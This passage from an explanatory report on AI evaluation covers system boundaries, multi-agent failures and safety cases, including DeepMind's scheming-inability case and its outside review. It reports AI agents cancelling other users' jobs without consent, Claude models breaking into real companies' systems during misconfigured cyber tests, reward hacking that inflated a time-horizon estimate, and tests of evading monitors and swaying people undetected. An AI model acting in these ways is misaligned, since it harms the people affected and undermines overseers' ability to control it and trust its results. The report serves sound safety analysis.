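Gringras also tested the effect of question format directly by writing 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Five models answered them both without a harness and in one that gave each of three workers the whole question.

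| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The harness made almost no difference. In multiple-choice form, the models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 both with and without it. In open-ended form, they gave 837 with it and 843 without. The scores depended instead on whether the question stayed intact, which also fits the map-reduce result.

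A multiple-choice question shows the model the flattering answer or the popular misconception, which the model has to produce itself when the question is open-ended. On MMLU, where the options include the correct answer and may help a model recognise it, removing them lowered the score. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of showing the options from the change in scoring. Software marked the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open-ended ones, so some of the 19.6 points may come from a lenient judge.

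The format even changed which model ranked best. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic in multiple-choice form, scoring 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus. In open-ended form, Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0%. People usually ask chatbots open-ended questions, so the second ranking is probably closer to what they would experience, if the judge was fair to both models.

The scoring method also affected the results. In an earlier version of the study, Gringras looked for refusals by searching for certain words. Keeping that method would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings. A safety report therefore needs to describe the question format and the scoring method as carefully as the harness.

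Gringras's headline finding is that the choice of benchmark explains 33 times as much variation as the choice of harness. This is less informative than the comparison of formats, which keeps the questions the same. Models resist sycophancy in about a third of answers and avoid bias in about nine-tenths, so much of the variation between benchmarks just reflects how hard they are.

All four benchmarks measure fairly mild faults. None tests whether a model would help with a serious crime or deceive the people supervising it, and Gringras leaves open whether tests of those behaviors would be equally sensitive to format.

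### From a model's answers to a deployment

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, turn the point about context into a rule about evidence. ("Alignment" means that a system behaves as people intend.) They distinguish four levels at which evaluators can collect evidence:

- the model, meaning the properties that training gave it
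- its responses to fixed inputs, which most benchmarks score
- its interaction with users over several turns
- the deployment, including the workflow, rules and people around it

Their main argument uses two medical advice systems built on the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The systems behave differently although the trained network is identical, so no test of the network alone can reveal which system is safer. In symbols:

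behaviour = *f*(model, harness, context)

Knowing the model doesn't determine the behaviour unless the harness and context are also fixed or make no difference.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't show how large the differences are in practice. Gringras's results suggest the differences are often around one point and sometimes more than fifteen. A developer that sells a product with one fixed harness can meet half the condition by testing that harness, though its customers will still vary. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that model-level tests are useful for claims about models, but they object to using a response-level score as evidence of how a deployment will behave.

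They also examined eleven benchmarks, and later five more, for eight features of interaction. None of the benchmarks scored whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by citing a source or admitting uncertainty. They chose them for relevance, not at random, so other benchmarks may score this. In a separate test with 180 conversations, instructing models to help users check answers raised one model's score to the maximum but left another's unchanged. A developer therefore can't assume that a safety feature that worked with its last model will work with its next one.

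### When the system is a group of agents

Many products now run several agents together, and a group can fail even if each agent behaves acceptably alone. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) demonstrates this unusually clearly. Each of the nine agents in a group could send a request to A or B, or wait. The group finished all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. Each prompt contained a number. In one condition, all members of a group saw the same number, and in another, the experimenters shuffled the same prompts so that each group saw a mixture. The agents' overall choices hardly changed, with 158 of 216 requests going to A in one condition and 160 in the other. But the mixture within groups let nine of the 24 groups finish every job. Testing the agents one at a time couldn't have revealed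 this effect, because both conditions used the same prompts.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that shared a goal. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The instructions asked for a program that catches at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people, for an average cost of at least $1,445. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught.

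The single agent wrote the whole program. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, all the same model. A second task, a news recommender, set accuracy against popularity in the same way. The table gives the team's safety score minus the single agent's, in percentage points.

| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
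| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 | −12 to −17 |

Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A good score for a single agent therefore doesn't predict how a team will behave, and neither does a good team score on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, and less likely to try to fix it when they found that it missed patients. Across the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher on average, but only 4 points higher after controlling for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This is a statistical association, and it was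 weaker for the news recommender. Making one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, together with a written safety specification, closed the gap most reliably, while group chats and mutual review did not.

The safety score needs careful interpretation because a program that treated everybody would score 100%. A lower score means that the team's result was less safe but cheaper, and a hospital administrator might have deliberately chosen the same trade-off. It is worrying that nobody in the team seems to have chosen it. The experiments used only Claude models, and Anthropic supported the work.

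In other groups, the agents work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving everyone with a team in which each user had their own agent. In one of the paper's four environments, four to sixteen researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The table gives the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible value.

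| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could send messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that couldn't | 7% | 2% |

As the teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet agents that ever did anything dropped from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents were less passive, and cancelled or cut back others' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so an evaluator who looked only at the total score would have preferred the agents that interfered.

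Better communication between agents didn't always help. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients and rebook the people they displaced. Opus 5 teams that could send direct messages succeeded less often than teams that could share only the calendar and patient notes (69.5% against 81.0%). This problem could be fixed, but only after someone had tested the agents as a group. Clear instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on information from other callers raised the messaging team's success from 70.5% to 95.3% across all the scenarios, above the 84.3% of a single agent handling every caller.

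For a product with several agents, the system boundary has to include all the agents, their communication channels, and anything they share. If the agents belong to unrelated owners, no single company controls the whole group, and a developer can test only the groups it thinks are likely to occur.

### The cautious boundary depends on the claim

Evaluators can't test every harness, context and group, so they are always somewhat uncertain about the system's surroundings. With a cautious boundary, mistakes about those surroundings make the claim look weaker than it is. Such a boundary leaves out anything that would support the claim unless it is certain to be present, and includes anything that might be present and would weaken the claim.

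| Claim | Cautious test |
|---|---|
| The model can't do this dangerous thing | strong tools, a large budget, safeguards off |
| The product won't help someone do it | safeguards that will be present, tested against a capable attacker |
| Attackers can do it in the real world | realistic targets, active defenders, only the access an attacker would have |

Filters and weak tools can hide what a model can do, which would make a claim that it lacks a dangerous ability look better supported than it is. AISI therefore switches off developers' filters and allows internet access in its cyber tests to match what a capable human attacker could use.

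For a claim about a product's safety, safeguards belong inside the boundary, but only if they will be there when it matters. A filter that the developer plans to add next month doesn't count, nor does one that customers can turn off. If business customers get looser filters than the public, the developer needs a separate test for each group or one test with the looser setting. (Earlier advice from OpenAI to mount the strongest credible attack still applies.)

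Tests with safeguards off show how much the safeguards have to hold back. The results also matter if someone steals the model or a filter fails. Some people object that these tests describe a product nobody can buy, which is true of many hosted models. That is a good reason to publish results with safeguards on as well, since people will otherwise mistake a measure of ability for a measure of danger to the public.

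The rule is harder to apply to behaviour such as sycophancy, because no single harness is the worst case for every model. A map-reduce harness made Opus 4.6 more sycophantic and Llama 4 less so. An evaluator has to test several likely harnesses and base the safety claim on the worst result, and should report how many they tried.

### What the Zero Energy result shows

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is AISI's hardest cyber range. The two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Only in April had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, first completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small and weakly defended network.

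According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computation. AISI reports a median cost of $168. If the true success rate on this network were below about 78%, twelve successes out of twelve would have less than a 5% chance of happening. The result is therefore very unlikely to be luck, but twelve runs on one network can't show how well the model would do on others.

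Zero Energy is a stronger test than an ordinary cyber range because AISI didn't plant a way in. On most ranges, designers leave a chain of weaknesses for the attacker to find, so a solution shows that the attacker found that chain. Here the models found routes that the designers hadn't intended. AISI disabled the safeguards and left out defenders, which is the right boundary for the claim that these models have a dangerous ability.

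The claim that an attacker could do the same to a real company requires a different boundary, and three features of the test would bias the result toward that claim. The safeguards were off, so the result doesn't describe the public version of either model. No security team was watching. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

The extra access matters most to anyone asking whether the models could have got in from outside. The runs didn't start outside, so they can't show this. If Sol had the same advantage, the mistake can't explain why Sol failed and the newer models succeeded, so the evidence of rapid progress would be largely unaffected.

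The success rate could be much lower with defenders present. Suppose a security team has a 20% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and throwing it out. An attack lasting 5.3 hours, as long as the quickest run, would then escape notice about 31% of the time (0.8 to the power of 5.3). At $50 an attempt, the expected cost of a success would be about $160 if the attacker moved to a new company after each failure. The 20% is invented, and a good team might do much better. But the example shows why the absence of defenders isn't enough to dismiss the result, since attacks this cheap are still a problem even if defenders stop two out of three.

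Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones on real software and hardware. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest tier. GPT-6 Astra is clearly much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its perfect record on Zero Energy doesn't mean it can break into every system.

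*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. That advice is sound even if no member of the public can use GPT-6.2 Astra this way today, because better defences take time to build and the safeguards on one company's model don't restrain other models with similar abilities.

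### Hosted models and open weights

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can place safeguards around it. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, as *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains. A cautious safety claim about Fable 5 as Anthropic serves it can count those safeguards, because customers can't bypass them unless they fail.

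The provider can also look beyond a single request. Narayanan and Kapoor considered this an important advantage of closed models because an analyst who reviews hundreds of requests from one account has much more context than a model answering one of them. OpenAI monitors accounts it considers higher risk across conversations and applies stricter limits to them.

In OpenAI's own tests with requests for forbidden cyber help, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. These figures cover only the models' refusals, not the full set of protections. If another filter stopped 90% of forbidden requests, multiplying the two failure rates for GPT-6 Astra would give 0.85%. But that calculation assumes that the two layers fail independently. If the filter misses every request that the model misses, it adds nothing and 8.5% still get through.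 McDermid and colleagues call this a common mode failure, and it is especially likely when both layers rely on the same model or the same training data. Developers therefore have to test the layers together instead of multiplying their separate scores.

A refusal rate also isn't the chance that an attacker fails, because attackers can try again. At a success rate of 8.5% per attempt, an attacker would need about twelve attempts on average to succeed once, if the attempts were independent. A provider that hosts the model may notice the repeated attempts and close the account before then. Its monitoring belongs in the safety claim only if someone has tested how quickly it works.

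The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained network, so anyone can run it on their own computer. A company that hosts the model may add filters, but users can avoid them by running a private copy, where nobody counts attempts or closes accounts. The only protections sure to come with the model are those in the weights, and users can change the weights too.

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, tried to put protection there by removing cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. TNW's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so removing the material undid about a sixth of the gain between models (9.5 of 57.5 points). Much of the remaining ability probably comes from general programming skill, which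 Moonshot could hardly remove without spoiling the product.

For an open model, the tests for dangerous ability and for safety are nearly the same. In both, evaluators have to assume strong tools and can count on almost no outside safeguards. A low score for dangerous ability is more valuable than it would be for a hosted model, because it doesn't depend on a provider continuing to guard against misuse, but it has to hold up after the changes a determined user could make. A high score is more serious because the developer can't recall the copies.

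Open models also trailed the leading closed models by only about seven months in AISI's tests on The Last Ones, as reported by The Decoder. AISI thought it might have slightly underestimated the open models because it hadn't tuned its setup for them. If that gap held, an open model would match the Zero Energy result sometime in 2027. AISI warns that the earlier gap doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the more recent jumps in ability. Even so, a company deciding how well to defend its network shouldn't count on the filters around hosted models, because those filters don't apply to open models, which could have similar abilities next year.

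## State what a safety case covers

After a test, with safeguards on or off, someone still has to judge whether the system is safe enough to use, given the result and everything else they know about the system and its surroundings. A safety case is a written argument for that judgement. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and many other industries have followed. The paper quotes a standard definition that requires the case to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Whoever writes a safety case therefore has to draw the system boundary first.

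### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is made up of claims, evidence and arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, and evidence as a test result, record or other item that establishes facts. It defines an argument as the rule that explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, makes a larger claim true.

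Suppose a company claims that its AI agent can't delete the customer database. Its evidence is that the agent failed in 500 attempts on a test account. The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is that the test account has the same permissions as the real one. If that is wrong, the test results are still accurate, but they no longer support the claim. Authors often leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI template that attaches evidence directly to a claim about cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two.

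A safety case's main claim, which the rest of the case supports, has to name the system, the setting, the harm and the period. "Our agent is safe" leaves out the last three, so readers will assume different ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* names all four in a few lines. It covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the risk that such agents start running outside their developer's control, and the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

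### DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't scheme

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm this way. Their reasoning ran as follows:

- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled people and basic situational awareness (knowing what it is and how people oversee it, and being able to use that knowledge).
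- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
- So it can't cause severe harm by scheming.

The bar for stealth comes from a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as skilled as those few to succeed. For the second step, DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model had to hide the evidence of a forbidden action, and in another it had to get past an automated monitor. Gemini did poorly on both and generally failed the situational awareness tests.

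The case doesn't have to prove that the model's goals are good, which nobody knows how to do reliably. It also holds if only one of the two inabilities is real, but this second advantage is smaller than it looks because the evidence for both comes from the same kind of test. A model that deliberately underperformed could make both inabilities appear real.

Six outside reviewers then spent about a day a week on the case for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026), they praised its clarity and DeepMind's decision to publish it, then judged it as if a decision to deploy the model depended on it. They graded how well the test results supported narrower and broader claims:

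| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment | weak |
| It doesn't reliably show the awareness that the tasks measure | moderate |
| It lacks the basic awareness that would matter in deployment | weak |

The test results are the same in every row. Part of the drop from moderate to weak comes from the tests, because nine of the eleven awareness tests check whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish a task. Much of the rest comes from what the top claim leaves undefined.

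### What "the AI model" includes

DeepMind's top claim is about "AI model X in deployment Y". The reviewers couldn't tell whether X meant only the trained network or also its harness, memory, tools and guardrails. They modeled a likely deployment as eleven components, including all of these and the people who assign and review the work. By their count, DeepMind's tests covered one component, the trained network.

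That count is a little harsh, because the awareness tests ran the model as an agent on a Linux machine and so must have included some kind of harness. But it was a test harness, and most tasks lasted a single session.

A real deployment can give a model abilities it lacks by itself. An agent with memory that persists between sessions can learn more about the company's monitoring than it could in any one session. A harness that carries out long chains of actions can combine file reads and configuration changes into a break-in without any single step looking suspicious enough to set off an alarm. If X includes these components, it might be able to scheme even if the model failed every test of that ability.

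Including guardrails could strengthen the claim if someone shows that they work. DeepMind's argument already relied on them, because a model needs to be very stealthy only if oversight catches clumsier attempts. Yet the case doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can step in or what they can block. The reviewers report a discouraging result from one of DeepMind's own tests, in which current models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

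### Where "internal deployment" ends

The case applies to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or anywhere in Google, a company of about 185,000 people. Suppose, using an invented rate, that each employee's use of the model has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing severe harm. The chance of at least one such event in a year is then about 0.1% with 1,000 independent users and about 17% with 185,000. The case relies on the same sixteen tests under either meaning, and those tests can't measure a rate anywhere near one in a million.

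What the model can access matters as much as how many people use it. A researcher may use it to summarise papers, while an engineer may let it edit the software that sends updates to Chrome or Android, which billions of people use. The reviewers therefore wanted to know which teams would have the model, what they would use it for and which systems it could access. If only a few DeepMind researchers had the model and it could not access Google's products, the existing evidence would support the safety case considerably better.

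### Which harms count, and until when

DeepMind didn't define "severe harm" in the safety case. In another paper, it described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. To proceed, the reviewers set their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

The reviewers cite two accidents against DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing severe harm, but only the first passes their own threshold. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Knight Capital is a counterexample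 only if the safety case also covers harms about half as large as the threshold.

It is also unclear which causes of harm the safety case covers. Most of DeepMind's paper is about harm through scheming, but the top claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose this broad wording deliberately because it assumed oversight would stop the harm whatever its cause. But tests of stealth and awareness have little bearing on other causes. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, a coding agent changes a cloud service's settings, the change passes the automatic checks, and a tired or hurried colleague approves it. The service then collapses under normal load and takes airlines and hospitals offline. The agent needs neither stealth nor awareness to cause this accident, so a claim that covers it needs different evidence.

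The case also had a loose end date. DeepMind extended it to the model's "immediate successors" within four months. Counted from publication, that period ended in September 2025, seven months before the review appeared. A date is easy to check but can come too late, because a new harness might change what the system can do within a week. DeepMind was also presumably working to add the abilities whose absence the case relied on, since models are more useful when they plan better and understand their situation. The reviewers asked for measurable triggers, such as a model update, a jump in test scores or wider access. Feakins and colleagues go further and object to writing a safety case only at deployment. In their field, engineers start it with the design and maintain it until the system is retired.

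### How DeepMind might answer

DeepMind took little part in the review. It explained what it meant by the top claim before the work began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the published review contains no reply from DeepMind.

DeepMind's original paper had already listed many of the weaknesses the reviewers raised, including tests that might be too specific, few and noisy human results to compare with, and the possibility that companies would oversee AI less strictly than staff. DeepMind still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to approve Gemini 2.5 Pro for release. The model's documentation cites the case, but DeepMind's later safety framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory.

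Some of the reviewers' demands, such as numerical risk targets, seem excessive if the safety case was a research paper but are reasonable if it supported a decision to deploy. Either way, the tests support quite well the narrower claim that in spring 2025, on sixteen tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed little of the stealth and awareness that scheming would require. DeepMind could have stated this claim at the top of the safety case.

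### RobotCorp draws the line

Some of the same reviewers then tried to use DeepMind's case as a customer would. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software.

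DeepMind's safety case was of little use to RobotCorp because it covered Google's offices and assumed Google's oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. The reviewers had also taken the harms in that case to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. The team therefore wrote a new top claim that the chance of the company's agent, including any updates, causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one casualty.

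They also listed what the case covers:

| Assured by this case | Relied on but not assured | Argued in separate cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 as configured, with RobotCorp's harness and permissions | Gemini 2.5 as Google supplies it | Harm that people cause on purpose with the agent |
| Checks on the code it writes | The internet and the wider network | Harm from the agent's honest mistakes |
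| Physical limits on the robots | Other company departments, and the law | |
| Monitoring for attacks on the company's other systems | The person who makes the decision | |

The middle column is the most useful to a reader, because it shows where the case could fail without any mistake by its authors. The right-hand column needs care. Malice and mistakes are still within the top claim, so the 1 in 10,000 holds only if someone writes those other cases and they succeed. The team divided the total as follows:

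1/10,000 = 1/20,000 (malice) + 1/40,000 (mistakes) + 1/40,000 (scheming)

This case therefore covers only a quarter of the permitted risk. Writing down the sum also reveals a gap in the draft. Scheming could cause harm through the robots' code or through the company's other systems, such as its finances, but the draft allows the full 1 in 40,000 for the code, leaving nothing for the other systems.

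The safety case should also state the period more precisely. The top claim is about harm "over the next 3 months", but the definition counts harm over the whole lifetime of products that contain the agent's code. A robot might injure someone five years after the agent wrote the faulty line. It is sensible to read the three months as limiting when the agent does the work, not when the harm occurs. Even on that reading, four consecutive periods would permit a total risk of about 1 in 2,500 a year.

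Barrett and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the agent is safe. They mark most of the evidence for the new controls as "to be gathered", and they give no derivation for the 1 in 10,000 figure. Partly for this reason, they changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work on the controls, which a draft case can reasonably support. They also recommend asking whether a safety case makes sense only because its authors narrowed the boundary. RobotCorp's case passes this test only if the two separate cases are written, because otherwise the narrower boundary hides the company's most ordinary risk, a coding mistake.

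### When an operating condition fails

RobotCorp's claim applies to one configuration, made up of a model version, a harness and a set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may still propose code but can't merge it until the team has repeated the checks. This is a claim limited to stated operating conditions. Such limits are often sensible, but the real risk then depends on how often the conditions hold:

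total risk = chance conditions hold × risk when they hold + chance they fail × risk when they fail

Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000 when the conditions hold and 5% when they don't, and that they fail 1% of the time. The total risk is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 6 in 10,000. The original claim is still true, but the company faces about six times the stated risk, most of it from the 1% of cases the claim doesn't cover.

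Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real companies or organisations during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests and Claude was online. The models were also running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is normal in such tests, so one wrong setting removed the main remaining protection, which was isolation from the internet.

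Anthropic was slow to find the incidents. It disclosed three of them on 30 July after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set of tests that had also been online. It found the fourth, from January, only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In April, the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had described a similar accident, in which a researcher tests an agent in a sandbox with unrestricted internet access.

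A stated condition therefore needs its own evidence. A rule that staff mustn't use the agent on safety documents is much weaker than a permission setting that prevents it, and even a setting needs an alarm for when it fails. RobotCorp admits in its draft that it has only the rule.

### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an argument of this kind about real models. Its section on misalignment rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that Anthropic would probably have noticed serious misalignment, and that monitoring and other measures would probably prevent a catastrophe if Anthropic had missed it.

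In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

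The review is also limited, because METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. But Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR states that it changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

The reason for a low risk determines how long the conclusion lasts. In simplified form, a catastrophe of this kind requires three things:

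risk = chance the model is able × chance it would try × chance nothing stops it

Suppose these chances are 2%, 10% and 50%, which gives a risk of 0.1%. (METR gives no such figures.) If the next model has a 50% chance of being able, the risk rises 25-fold to 2.5%, even if its goals and the safeguards are no worse. If the low risk came from well-tested safeguards instead, a more able model might still defeat them, but the developer would be working to keep that chance low, whereas it is actively trying to make its models more able. Barrett and colleagues expect that inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable systems.

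The timing of METR's review shows how quickly such a conclusion can go out of date. Anthropic's report covers models as of 15 July, before the release of Claude Opus 5, and the review appeared in October, 97 days after that date. If the report's conclusion had been valid for three months, as RobotCorp's was, it would have expired five days before the review came out.

A second review covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and based on much greater access to Anthropic's data, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anyone applying the low-risk conclusion to a later model would need new evidence.

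Anthropic had earlier argued that its assessment covered future models within a specified scope as well as named models, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This avoids writing a new case for every small update, but someone has to check that each new model falls within that scope before relying on the assessment.

### Who answers for the model and who for the product

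RobotCorp depends on Gemini, a model it can't inspect or control. It doesn't know how Google trained the model. Google could describe how Gemini behaves in tests, but wouldn't know what permissions RobotCorp gave it. A safety case that spans companies therefore has to assign responsibility for each part.

The European Union's AI Act draws a similar line in law. It treats a general-purpose model as a component that becomes an AI system only when further parts, such as a user interface, are added. The model's provider must document it and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. For the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A company that builds a high-risk system, such as one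 for screening job applicants, is responsible for that system in its intended use, and its duties include managing risks, testing and making human oversight possible. The organisation that uses the system must follow the instructions and assign people to oversee it. One company may hold more than one of these roles.

This division settles many questions, but it wouldn't produce RobotCorp's safety case. Writing software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so most of the duties for systems probably wouldn't apply to the coding agent, although other product safety law would apply to the robots. A supplier can also describe a model's limits fully without arguing that the model is safe in any particular product. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found no standard way to list what a system depends on or who is responsible where two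 companies' parts meet. It also notes that the roles become unclear when a customer retrains a model and passes it on.

Barrett and colleagues propose borrowing a practice from railways and car making, where a supplier sells a component together with its own safety case. An AI model's safety case would state the conditions under which the supplier's claims hold, what the customer has to do to maintain them, and the known ways the model fails. It would also include test results tied to a specific version of the model, so that customers could tell when the results no longer applied. They found that AI developers don't provide such cases.

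RobotCorp's own conditions are hard to enforce without a supplier contract that covers model updates. Lee and colleagues warn that customers may not control when a supplier updates a model, or even know that it has. RobotCorp's rule stops the agent from merging code after a model change, but this works only if RobotCorp learns of the change. Its contract with Google would need to keep the model version fixed or guarantee notice before an update.

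## Write the boundary into the report and check other people's

Unless a report names the model version, harness and permissions that the evaluator tested, a customer such as RobotCorp can't tell when the result no longer applies. Many published results omit at least one of these details. A short form attached to the result would supply them, and readers can fill in the same form for other people's results.

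### A form with seven lines

| Line | What to write |
|---|---|
| Claim | The sentence that the result should support, and the tasks used as evidence for it |
| Tested system | Model version, reasoning setting, harness, tools and date of the test |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, attempts, steps and time, and what the runs cost |
| Human work | What people did before, during and after the runs |
| Safeguards | Which filters, monitors and refusals were active |
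| Exclusions | Costs, components, people and failed runs that the result leaves out |
| Validity checks | How the evaluator looked for cheating, leaked answers, refusals and broken tasks, and how the score changed as a result |

An empty cell is ambiguous. If the entry for tools is blank, the model may have had none, or the evaluator may have forgotten to record them. Whoever fills in the form should write "none", "unknown" or "withheld" instead of leaving a cell blank.

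Most of the form comes from OpenAI's playbook, which lists six things that evaluators of advanced agents should report: the claim, the content of the tasks, the tested system (including its safeguards), the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. Validity checks can change a result as much as any other item. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task). Without those successes, the estimate was about 6 hours.

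Zhang and colleagues propose a more detailed standard for one part of the system, the harness. Their "Harness Card" has seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability (what the harness logs), verification and governance (permissions and human approval). The card for their own most elaborate harness lists a limit of 50 steps and 120 seconds per step, a 32,000-token context, three retries after a failure and full logs of every run. A reader can compare two cards to see which parts of the harnesses differ.

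The third source is a position paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, *Stop Reporting System-Level AI Reasoning as Individual Model Capability*. It proposes a protocol called SCRP that relates scores to the computation behind them. A survey of search methods, *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), describes a protocol with the same initials, though not necessarily the same one, and its formula illustrates the idea. Suppose one model writes candidate answers and another scores them. The computation for one question is then roughly:

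total = 2 × writer's size × writer's tokens + 2 × scorer's size × scorer's tokens + other checking

A model's size is its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and the model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If a system writes ten answers and a model of the same size processes the same number of tokens to score them, the system uses about twenty times the computation of a single answer. Companies rarely publish the size of their commercial models, so outsiders can seldom use this formula. The form therefore has fields for tokens and cost instead.

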